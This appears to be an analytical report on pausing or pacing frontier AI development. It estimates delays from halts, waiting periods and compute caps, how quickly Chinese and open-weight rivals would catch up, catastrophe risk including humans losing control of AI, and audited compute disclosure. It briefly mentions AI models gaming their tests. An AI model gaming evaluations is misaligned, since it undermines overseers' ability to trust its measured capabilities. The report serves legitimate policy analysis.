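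The fit is good, but it covers only two families, and most of the time horizons are inferred from other benchmarks. The test also addresses only the first step. The forecast depends just as much on the claim that experimental compute, rather than researchers, limits algorithmic progress, which the test cannot show.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then manage month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years late. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period. If s falls as compute grows, as the flattening might suggest, the delays would be longer, with week-long tasks at 50% reliability arriving seven years late instead of two.

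The delay from a halt shrinks over time, because the company has the chips to catch up, whereas the delay from a lasting slowdown in compute keeps growing. A forecast that a lasting slowdown would cause a delay of several years therefore can't be used to estimate what a six-month halt would achieve while chip deliveries continue.

Recent progress has also been faster than the rate the forecast started from. *METR Time Horizons* gives an updated trend in which the time horizons of recent models double about every 3.5 months, or grow tenfold in a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier this year, could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. At that rate, time horizons would reach a working month, about 160 hours, in 2027. This is before the projected slowdown in compute begins, so the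 four-year delay for this milestone would disappear. The speed-up is also hard to explain with the theory, unless compute growth sped up to match.

### If AI labour or stored ideas matter more

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which automated researchers accelerate progress without more chips. When they add human researchers as a second input in an appendix, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But the number of human researchers grows slowly, and automated researchers could multiply much faster.

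Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, studies the case they exclude, in which compute and human staff stay fixed while AI progress feeds back into research. Models become able to do a larger share of research tasks, and they get more work out of each chip. Tadepalli finds that progress accelerates by itself only if both happen fast enough. If models only become more efficient, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. If models only become able to do more tasks, the same chips have to cover more work.

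Each condition holds when its "return" is above 1, meaning that a doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the relevant quantity. The estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both have wide ranges that include values at which the condition fails. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations. However, Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out a possible shortage of compute for experiments, the bottleneck on which Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast. The 49% is therefore not the probability that their forecast fails.

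If AI labour can drive progress on its own, slowing the supply of chips delays progress less than Whitfill and colleagues project. The delay from a complete halt could be longer or shorter. A faster climb would lengthen it by leaving less time to catch up. If the climb took 6 months at full speed instead of 18, a six-month halt at the start would delay TED-AI by 4.4 months instead of 2.4. But automated researchers run on chips, so new chips would add both workers and experiments, and research might respond more strongly to compute than Gan assumes. With an exponent of 1 and the original 18 months, the delay falls to about one month.

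Ideas that researchers store up during a halt shorten the delay in every case. In Gan's equation, a company with no research compute makes no progress, but real researchers can keep thinking, writing code and preparing data. This backlog of ideas could be large. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3.5 a year, with a very wide margin of error, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* puts the figure at about six. Half a year of normal algorithmic progress therefore multiplies effective compute by roughly 1.9 to 2.4, about as much as the doubling of chips in Gan's scenario.

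Researchers could not build up all of that without experiments. But if a quarter of normal research progress continued during a six-month halt at the start, and the company could use all of it on restarting, the delay of TED-AI would fall from 2.4 months to 1.8. If half continued, the delay would be 1.2 months.

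## Estimates of the delay from particular halts

Gan's equation gives the delay from a complete halt, but most halts under discussion are partial. Nearly all published estimates for partial halts come from a more detailed simulation, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model.

### How the model works

The simulation runs forward from the present and centres on effective compute, which combines training compute with the efficiency of the methods. Training compute follows a fixed projection regardless of AI progress, while efficiency grows through research. Better models do more of the research labour, which leads to better methods and, in turn, better models.

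The strength of this loop matters more than anything else in the model. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether the loop can keep accelerating progress even if the supply of chips stays the same. He takes METR's findings at Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but as only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

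An Automated Coder arrives in the simulation once effective compute reaches a certain level. Nobody can observe that level, so the forecasters infer it from trends they can observe. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use METR's time horizons, company revenue, and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Each forecaster decides how much weight each trend gets. They like uplift best, and they give a simple version of the calculation, which comes down to

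*months until an Automated Coder = D × log₂[(U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1)]*

where U_now is today's uplift, U_AC is the uplift an Automated Coder would give, and D is the number of months in which uplift minus 1 doubles. (An uplift of 1 means no help at all, hence the subtraction.) In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put today's uplift at 2, the uplift at Automated Coder at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and an Automated Coder in May 2028.

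The inputs combine measurement and judgement. A METR study put today's uplift at 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4, which is probably too high. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a compromise between these and other evidence. The formula would have given May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with 4. The uplift at Automated Coder is entirely a judgement, and the full model uses 32 instead of 20.

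The time-horizon method has the same problem, because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the required task length from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6, then new, was so impressive. There is even less to measure for research taste, which the later milestones depend on.

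Since August, the simulation has accounted for the fact that a company has to train an AI model with its new methods before it benefits from them. This change matters for pauses in particular because it makes very fast progress less likely and allows the simulation to represent a late training run.

Every delay below is the difference between two runs of the simulation, one with a restriction and one without. The unrestricted run has changed a great deal. In August Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expects the fastest progress, gave even odds that SAR would arrive before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They had changed their minds because of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

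### What the simulation gives

Lifland's estimates are medians. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock ran the group's latest model themselves and estimated the delay to superintelligence, a later milestone than TED-AI. Larsen and Dean estimated the effect of a compute cap.

| Policy | Start | Milestone | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | November 2026 | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
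| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | – | SAR | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | – | TED-AI | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | – | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90 day waiting period | January 2027 | SAR | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90 day waiting period | January 2027 | TED-AI | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
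| 60-day waiting period | – | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Compute cap of 15% | January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | about a year | Larsen and Dean |

The estimate in the last row is the least precise. Larsen and Dean call it rough, and the "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI-driven research rapidly accelerates, is less clearly defined than a milestone such as TED-AI. Their cap is also stricter than the 19% in their example of how a company might divide its compute.

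The figures for 60 to 90 days are generous, as Lifland says, because they assume the rule applies to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might improve its research models in steps too small to trigger the wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a rule that would close this gap by comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so that many small steps eventually count as a large one.

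### Why a two-week wait outweighs six weeks without a run

A 14-day wait delays TED-AI about ten times as long as a six-week delay to a training run does, because the wait applies on every day of progress towards TED-AI, while the training run is delayed only once.

Once Anthropic starts its run, it can make up much of the lost time. In Gan's equation, even a complete six-week halt at the start of the climb delays TED-AI by only 15 days, so a delay of 2 to 3 days from a single late run is plausible. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate also excludes the effect of moving more than 100 employees to safety work.

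Under a waiting period, researchers always work with the best model whose wait has ended. That model is only slightly behind the newest one, as Gould and Bostock point out, so the rule slows research only a little on any given day. But the slowdown recurs every day, and it grows as progress speeds up, because a two-week-old model is then further behind.

A short calculation shows what this adds up to. Suppose that help from AI multiplies research productivity by P between the day the rule starts and the day the milestone arrives. A company with a waiting period of w days does its research at the productivity it had reached w days before. If the wait is short and research compute stays constant, the lost time adds up to

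*delay ≈ w × ln P*

Gan assumes that productivity rises tenfold between Automated Coder and TED-AI. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so a 14-day wait delays TED-AI by about 32 days. This is close to Lifland's four weeks and to Gould and Bostock's 37 days, although it comes from one line of algebra. By the same formula, the delay to SAR is shorter because AI has raised productivity less by then.

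The formula overestimates the delay from longer waits. A long wait slows a company's progress, so its older models are less far behind than they would have been. Gould and Bostock's results fit this pattern, with a delay of 2.6 times the wait at 14 days and 2.1 times at 60 days.

Under annawang's rule, a developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days after that, the developer may use that version only for safety testing, though it may continue to train it. The delay would be much longer if the rule also stopped the developer from training the next model during the wait. annawang considered this and decided against it. Blocking training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing, and better methods would accumulate in the meantime, ready for use as soon as training resumed.

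The 14-day figures hold only if the company keeps the rule until the milestone is reached. Anthropic has adopted the rule as an experiment. If it dropped the rule halfway, its researchers would have the newest model the same day, and progress would return to full speed just as the rule was starting to have a significant effect.

### Caps act early, waiting periods late

A compute cap, by contrast, slows a company's progress at once, even if AI contributes nothing to research. A company that cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 15% loses more than three quarters of its compute for that research on the first day.

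One can compare the two rules using Gan's equation, assuming that each starts at Automated Coder, with the same 18-month climb to TED-AI and the same growth in chips as before. The figures are this report's own calculations, in months.

| Rule | First half of the capability index | Second half | Delay of TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1 | 2.9 | – |
| Compute cap of 15% | 23.4 | 3.6 | about 9 |
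| 60-day waiting period | 16.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 |

The cap delays TED-AI more than three times as long as the waiting period does, but almost all of the extra time comes in the first half. In the second half, when the most capable systems appear, the cap adds about three weeks and the waiting period adds more than five. By then, a capped company has received another eight months of chips, and 15% of its much larger stock is a lot of compute.

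The AI Futures Project considers this the main weakness of a constant cap. It would prefer the extra time to come later, when capabilities are higher, because going too fast is most dangerous then and more capable models could help with safety research. But if companies cannot protect their models from theft, extra time at lower capability levels is also useful, because any stolen models would be less capable. A regulator could also correct the weakness by lowering the cap as capabilities rise, and the group proposes adjusting compute shares to measured capabilities.

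The group also favours waiting periods because they slow progress most if AI-driven research turns out to be very fast, and hardly at all if it doesn't. People who doubt that AI research will accelerate can therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to cause little delay.

The choice also depends on what has driven recent progress. Tadepalli uses an equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

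*software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45*

If research compute falls from 64% to 15% of the total and labour stays the same, software progress slows to about 52% of its old speed. Progress would probably slow further, because automated researchers need some of the same chips. Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI and concludes that this favours rules that restrict research compute. If that estimate is right, P in the formula above is smaller than the AI Futures Project assumes, and a waiting period gives less time.

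elifland and romeo rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and say they may well change their minds. They would prefer both together, for the immediate slowdown from the cap and the long-term one from the wait. The difference is small enough for them that, if one is much easier to get adopted, they would push for that one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, welcome a Californian bill that combines the two, but warn that its exemption for small models could defeat the waiting period, since a new small model may already beat a large one that is several months old.

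### How far to trust the figures

The estimates agree fairly well, but that isn't strong evidence because they are not independent. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Gan's equation is simpler and separate, but the 18-month climb comes from the same group.

The theory of Whitfill and colleagues, which leaves out AI-driven research, provides an independent check on the estimate for the cap. If a company cuts the share of its compute used for research from 64% to 15%, its research compute falls behind by a fixed length of time. In this theory, its capabilities lag by the same length of time in the long run. If compute grows fourfold a year, as Gan assumes, the lag is about a year. At the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, it is almost two years. The theory therefore supports the estimate of a year for the cap, which may even be low. It does not support the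 estimates for waiting periods, because a waiting period causes no delay in a theory without AI-driven research.

The dates are very uncertain. In August, Lifland's 80% range for Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, with a median of January 2030. Three months later, Lifland expected SAR, which comes after Automated Coder, in 2027. The forecast had moved by more than two years, longer than any delay in the first table. In the November update, the forecasters also warn of possible errors in the modelling, though they think it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions.

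Part of the error in a forecast date cancels out in the estimated delay, because both runs of the simulation share the same inputs. The remaining error comes from the strength of the feedback loop, which determines how much delay a waiting period causes. Lifland says that the medians for the 60 to 90 day wait come from wide distributions.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, challenges the model by changing one of its assumptions. In this variant, researchers run small experiments and then repeat the best result at full scale, where part of the gain can be lost. The remaining improvement in the test score may or may not make the AI better at anything people want. "Transfer" is the share of a small-scale gain that survives at full scale, and "validity" is how well the test score reflects real value.

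AI can learn to improve transfer quickly, because the full-scale run soon shows which predictions were right. Validity is harder to learn, since researchers have to try the results in the real world and catch models that game the test. The AI Futures Project assumes that research taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin keeps that rate for transfer but assumes 0.5 for validity, and TED-AI then arrives in February 2029. With a rate of 3 for both, it arrives in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027.

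Changing that one parameter moves TED-AI by 20 months, more than a 15% cap would. Both the 0.5 and the 3 are assumptions. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that AI is improving quickly at nearly everything, and is only a couple of years behind on tasks whose results are hard to check. Todd lists research taste among the few skills that may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast. This supports a rate below 3 for validity, but perhaps not one as low as 0.5.

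If ronbodkin is right, the world would get most of Amodei's extra time without any policy. A cap would also gain nearly its full year, because it would have longer to take effect. A single late training run would matter even less than it does now.

### An extra year or two

Amodei hopes that pacing could give an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities. He has described the waiting period as a control rod for the loop in which AI improves AI. But in Lifland's median estimates, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays TED-AI by at most five months, and Anthropic's own measures, the late run and the 14-day rule, add up to about a month. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals, in their current form, would not provide the extra year or two, regardless of whether a year or two would be enough time to reduce the risk.

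Amodei treats 60 to 90 days as a starting point and would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially. At Gould and Bostock's ratio of 2.1, a year's delay would need a wait of about six months, and probably longer because the ratio falls as waits lengthen. The nine months that the AI Futures Project suggested in August is therefore much closer than Amodei's proposal to the wait his goal requires.

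The cap is the only measure in the table that gives a delay of at least a year by itself. Amodei is less enthusiastic about caps than Lifland is, and would rather block the training or use of models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. A 15% cap and a 60 to 90 day wait would together give 15 to 17 months if the two delays added up. The total would probably be smaller, because models improve more slowly under a cap, so an older model is less of a handicap.

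These estimates all assume that the halt starts in January 2027. Kokotajlo's median date for SAR is now May 2027. If he is right, a rule that took effect in April would have about a month to delay the full automation of AI research.

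## Rivals who keep training

A pause keeps a dangerous capability out of the world only until somebody else develops it. If one developer halts and the others carry on, then

*delay for the world = the smaller of the halted developer's own delay and its lead over the next developer*

A developer's lead is how much later the next developer would reach the same capability. If a company leads by two months and halts for five years, it delays the capability by two months. Supporters of a pause therefore want as many developers as possible to join, so that the closest developer outside the group is further behind.

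### When one company stops

The leading American companies' models are very close in capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which was then less than eight weeks old. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic moved ahead in November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, eight points more than Gemini 4 Argon.

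It is hard to say how long an eight-point gain takes. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, which would make the gap about seven months. But Anthropic went from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, also eight points, in at most ten weeks. When progress has sped up, the long-run trend overestimates the time needed, so ten weeks is probably the better guide.

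If Anthropic stopped all its research, OpenAI or Google would probably reach Anthropic's present level within weeks or a few months. A six-month halt would then gain at most the 2.4 months from Gan's example, and perhaps nothing if OpenAI is as close as it was in October. Outsiders can't be sure, because they only see the models that companies release.

### How far behind China and open-weight models are

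If all the American companies stopped, the next developers would be Chinese. The usual way to measure their lag is to find when the frontier first reached a new model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. When its weights came out on 4 November, it matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

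scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, made the same comparison for the earlier Kimi K3 on two different indices. Two other groups looked only at cyberattack skills. They are Epoch AI, in a report by Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute.

| Comparison | Measure | Lag | Source |
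|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models, 2023–2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3 and US models, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | about 1.5 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 and US models, July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | about 5 months | scaling01 |
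| Open-weight and closed models, July 2026 | AISI's cyber tests | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight and closed models, October 2026 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the best US open-weight model, and closed models, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 177 days | Raschka |

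The choice of tests explains much of the spread. In July, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 was good at both. Epoch's index adjusts for the difficulty of each test and covers more mathematics, where Kimi K3 was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. The UK institute's range has a similar cause. The best open-weight model in July trailed by about four months on narrow cyber tasks and about seven on long, multi-step attacks.

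A change of tests can also make the same model look much worse. In late October Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, scientific research and more private test questions to its index. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) points out in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world on the old version and ranks twelfth on the new one. It scores 47, against 65 for Fable 5.2 and 62 for the best models from OpenAI and Google. A gap in points does not show how many months separate the models, and the same is true of the 2.7% gap from Stanford's AI Index that Caixin Global (2026) reported as near parity.

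These lags all count from public releases. The true lead may be longer, because Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. The lead may also be longer for the newest models than for older ones. In July, scaling01 projected from the trend that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview's general capability about 11 months after its announcement, twice the lag the table gives for Kimi K3. Chinese models have caught up faster than that in cyberattacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a model from October with one from June, and AISI concludes that the gap has stayed broadly the same.

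Some Chinese models are also open-weight, but the two groups' lags behind the frontier matter for different reasons. The Chinese lag limits how long the United States can pause alone. Companies can guard a new capability only until open-weight models catch up, because users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and nobody can recall it.

### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

Each of these figures measures how far a follower trails a leader that is still advancing. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that a decision about pausing depends on what the gap would become if the United States slowed down. It divides Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part that comes from the United States through channels such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation,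 which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the United States stops, this second source begins to shrink.

Gan puts this into an equation:

*follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)*

The follower's own research speeds up as its compute and models improve. The second term is diffusion, or copying in a broad sense. Copying closes a share δ of the gap each month. The further behind the follower is, the more it can copy.

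Suppose the follower is 60 points behind and gains 10 points a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from copying. (The points are invented.) At that speed it is six months behind. Now the leader halts. After six months the follower has gained about 41 points, but there is little left to copy, and its speed has dropped to 4.5 points a month. It needs another six months for the last 19 points. If its own research runs at a constant speed, the general formula is

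*catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u)*

where u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment of the halt. Here u is 4 and δ is 8/60, which gives 12 months.

Gan's full model lets the follower's research accelerate. In it, a follower with a six-month lag that gets 81% of its early progress from copying also needs 12 months. If the follower copies less, it must do more of its own research to keep pace, and it then catches up sooner:

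| Share of early progress from copying | Speed of own research, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| 0%, with the leader's compute | 1.00 | 4.4 months |

A follower with as much compute as the leader needs less than six months to catch up because it can use today's chips, while the leader had fewer when it made the same progress.

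Gan inferred the 81% from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured it. The group judged that the American lead is 4 to 8 months and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan used a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time to calculate how much copying those figures imply. The model therefore shows that the two figures can both be true, but it is not independent evidence that catching up would take a year. The implied share also depends heavily on the lead. In the simpler version of the model, it is 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

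### Would a pause hand the lead to China?

Many opponents of a pause think even a short one is too dangerous. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, the columnist Thiessen (2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who argues that a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up, because the leader can use its AI to build better AI and so keeps improving faster. During the Cold War, by contrast, a country that fell behind in missiles could build more of them.

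Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead in AI is worth. It is unclear which capabilities count, how large a lead has to be, and how a slightly better model would produce military dominance when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that the objection to pausing rests on a misreading of what Beijing can do.

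Supporters of a slowdown also reply that much of the American lead could be stolen anyway. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls a lead that a rival can steal overnight "functionally illusory". The AI Futures Project points out that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state, so if they race to superhuman AI, China may have it almost immediately afterwards. If they slow down and use the time to improve security, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal, and the American lead at the most dangerous levels of capability might even grow.

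Gan's figures partly support this reply. Halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly what chip controls try to do, lengthens it to only 13.3. But the copying in Gan's figures is gradual, whereas a thief who takes a model's weights closes the whole gap at once. The reply therefore works only if companies secure their models during the slowdown. It also assumes that American companies have little to gain from copying in return. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

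Parrack also argues that steady development may be no slower than rushing, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. But this evidence comes from one company's bad year, and a slower company might have had some of the same failures.

### Nine times the compute

Parrack mainly argues that the lasting American advantage is compute. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and AI turns compute into research labour. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, since many experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, making its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American company could therefore match its counterpart's research speed with a fraction of its chips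 and use the rest for safety and security.

The United States could also run far more AI than China. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If China spends half a unit on research and the United States matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left for AI workers in the economy and the military, 17 times China's 0.5.

Other counts put the ratio somewhat lower. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), also gives a ratio of seven and puts the American lead at six to nine months. The difference between seven and nine hardly affects the argument. Whether one compares countries or companies matters more. If China pooled its chips in one project while the American companies kept theirs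 apart, each American company would be competing with the whole of China, and the advantage would be much smaller. Parrack considers both this objection and the possibility that export controls fail. Anthropic also treats the controls as decisive. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, the United States tightens them and disrupts distillation. In the other, it leaves the loopholes open and Chinese companies catch up.

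The 12-month catch-up time can also be tested against compute. Gan's follower does its own research at 13% of the leader's speed. In the model, speed grows with the square root of compute, so a follower this slow would have only 1.7% of the leader's compute. China has far more than that. With a ninth of the leader's compute, its own research would run at a third of the leader's speed, and interpolating between the rows of Gan's table gives a catch-up time of about eight months. Parrack's comparison of single companies implies about half the leader's speed, which gives a catch-up time of seven months.

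Chinese research may be slower than China's chips suggest, for example because it relies on American models. But if the compute figures are right, China would probably catch up seven or eight months into a unilateral American pause, rather than a year.

China would not necessarily win once it drew level, because a follower with nothing left to copy moves at the speed of its own research. In Gan's calibration, the leader can halt for three years, restart, and still be the first to reach TED-AI, in month 39.6. This contradicts Brose's claim that a lost lead is lost forever, but the result holds only if the follower is very weak. If I give the follower a third of the leader's speed in the same equation, it reaches TED-AI in month 34, before the leader has restarted. If the halt lasted one year instead, the leader would still arrive first, in about month 23. Drawing level could matter in itself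 if a country can use a temporary lead before either side reaches TED-AI.

### Slowing down without stopping

The AI Futures Project says the United States can slow down while it is ahead and speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. Gan finds that, to keep its lead, the leader only has to move as fast as the follower's own research, which takes 0.86% of the leader's compute in the calibration. If the leader uses 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. If the follower moves at a third of the leader's speed, the leader needs about 5.6%, still far below the 15% cap discussed earlier.

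However, a leader can stay ahead and still make the world less safe. Gan calculates the probability of a catastrophe, such as humans losing control of AI, when the follower races and the leader adopts various limits. The result depends on whether the first country to reach TED-AI ends the danger from both countries, for example by using its AI defensively, or the other country carries on and adds its own risk.

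| What the leader does | Probability of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | If both countries continue to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Adopts a waiting period | 87% | 97% |
| Keeps risk below a monthly ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of compute and gives 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Halts for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% | 94% |
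| Halts for 12 months and gives all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |

If the leader had no rivals, the waiting period would lower its risk from 75% to 68%, and the ceiling would lower it to 65%. With a follower racing to catch up, both make the total risk higher than in an open race. They slow the leader mostly in the late stages of development, when every month is dangerous, and the follower catches up with highly capable models and poor safety. This weakens the case for favouring waiting periods because they act late.

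The levels in the table mean little, because they start from a 75% risk that the AI Futures Project gave only as an example. The ranking is more interesting, but it also depends on assumptions. For example, the waiting period is slightly better than racing in the last column, where the first arrival does not end the danger. Gan also fixes the follower's path, so China in the model never slows down in response to American restraint.

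### What China might do

American guesses about how China would respond to a slowdown or a safety deal differ. The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow an American slowdown because it also wants AI development to be safe. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and proposes that the United States use the threat of throttling to obtain a mutual deal. If China would refuse such terms, the simplest joint pause, in which everybody stops where they are, has a serious problem because it freezes the gap. Anthropic, by contrast, expects safety talks with China to go best if America has successfully defended its compute advantage.

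祁's article gives one Chinese industry insider's view, though it is about the widening gap rather than a pause. 祁 suspects that the Americans have pulled ahead again partly because their AI has begun to improve itself. 祁 also writes that American companies are trying to stop their capabilities from spreading, which forces those behind to depend more on their own models, chips, data and original training methods. If Chinese developers respond that way, measures against copying would lower the copying term in Gan's equation but raise the term for a follower's own research. A later American pause would then be shorter, because a follower that depends on its own research catches up faster.

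The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways to verify an agreement.

### When the leading countries stop together

The AI Futures Project estimates that a domestic slowdown can gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. In its plan, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

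A joint pause keeps the capability gap constant, but the time a follower would need to catch up by cheating shrinks because both countries continue to accumulate chips. In Gan's calibration, it would need 12 months if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The longer the pause lasts, the less time each side has to notice cheating and respond, so verification becomes more demanding.

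The next developers would then be in countries outside the agreement. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 18% of the world's AI compute has gone to countries other than the United States and China, which is more than China has. It is spread over many countries, and American companies probably control part of it, so no single outsider is as strong as China. But outsiders could start from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which they can download today, and Magic's cheap pretraining run suggests that even a small company can build a strong base model. For a pause to last several years, these countries would have to join, or the two leading powers would have to control the supply of chips to them.

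## Checking and enforcing a pause

A company that promises to pause training but secretly continues gets ahead of those that keep the promise. Companies and countries therefore have little reason to join a pause unless they can tell whether others are complying, and unless those who break it face consequences.

### Audited compute disclosure

The most detailed scheme for companies comes from Larsen and Dean, who call it verified compute allocation disclosures. It has four steps.

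The company first logs in a database every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records who started the job and when, what type of chip it used and for how many chip-hours. Entries for research jobs also include the code, the datasets and the identity of any AI agent that started the job. Entries for jobs that run a model include the model's name, the number of tokens and usually a transcript, unless the company has agreed not to keep the customer's data.

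AI classifiers and human reviewers then decide which of the company's jobs count as capability research. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 hours, and estimates how much compute sits idle. Serving customers can also contribute to capability research if the company trains on the results. In Larsen and Dean's example, including this raises capability research's share of compute from 64% to 66%.

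In the third step the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 projects that it did not count as capability research, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of that compute had really gone to capability research, the chance that none of the 30 projects would show it is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If only 2% had, a single sample would miss it more than half the time, but ten samples over twenty weeks would all miss it only about 0.2% of the time. (This assumes that readers can recognise a mislabelled project from its description.)

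Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Lifland divides this into two tasks: checking that the compute the auditors can see is used as the company claims, and checking that there is no other compute. The second requires both the company's logs and an inventory of its chips. Lifland argues that almost every kind of pause short of switching the chips off needs both checks. Under a waiting period, for instance, the auditors have to know that no hidden job is running the new model.

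Companies could evade the basic scheme, and Larsen and Dean think it is too weak to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even during a slowdown.

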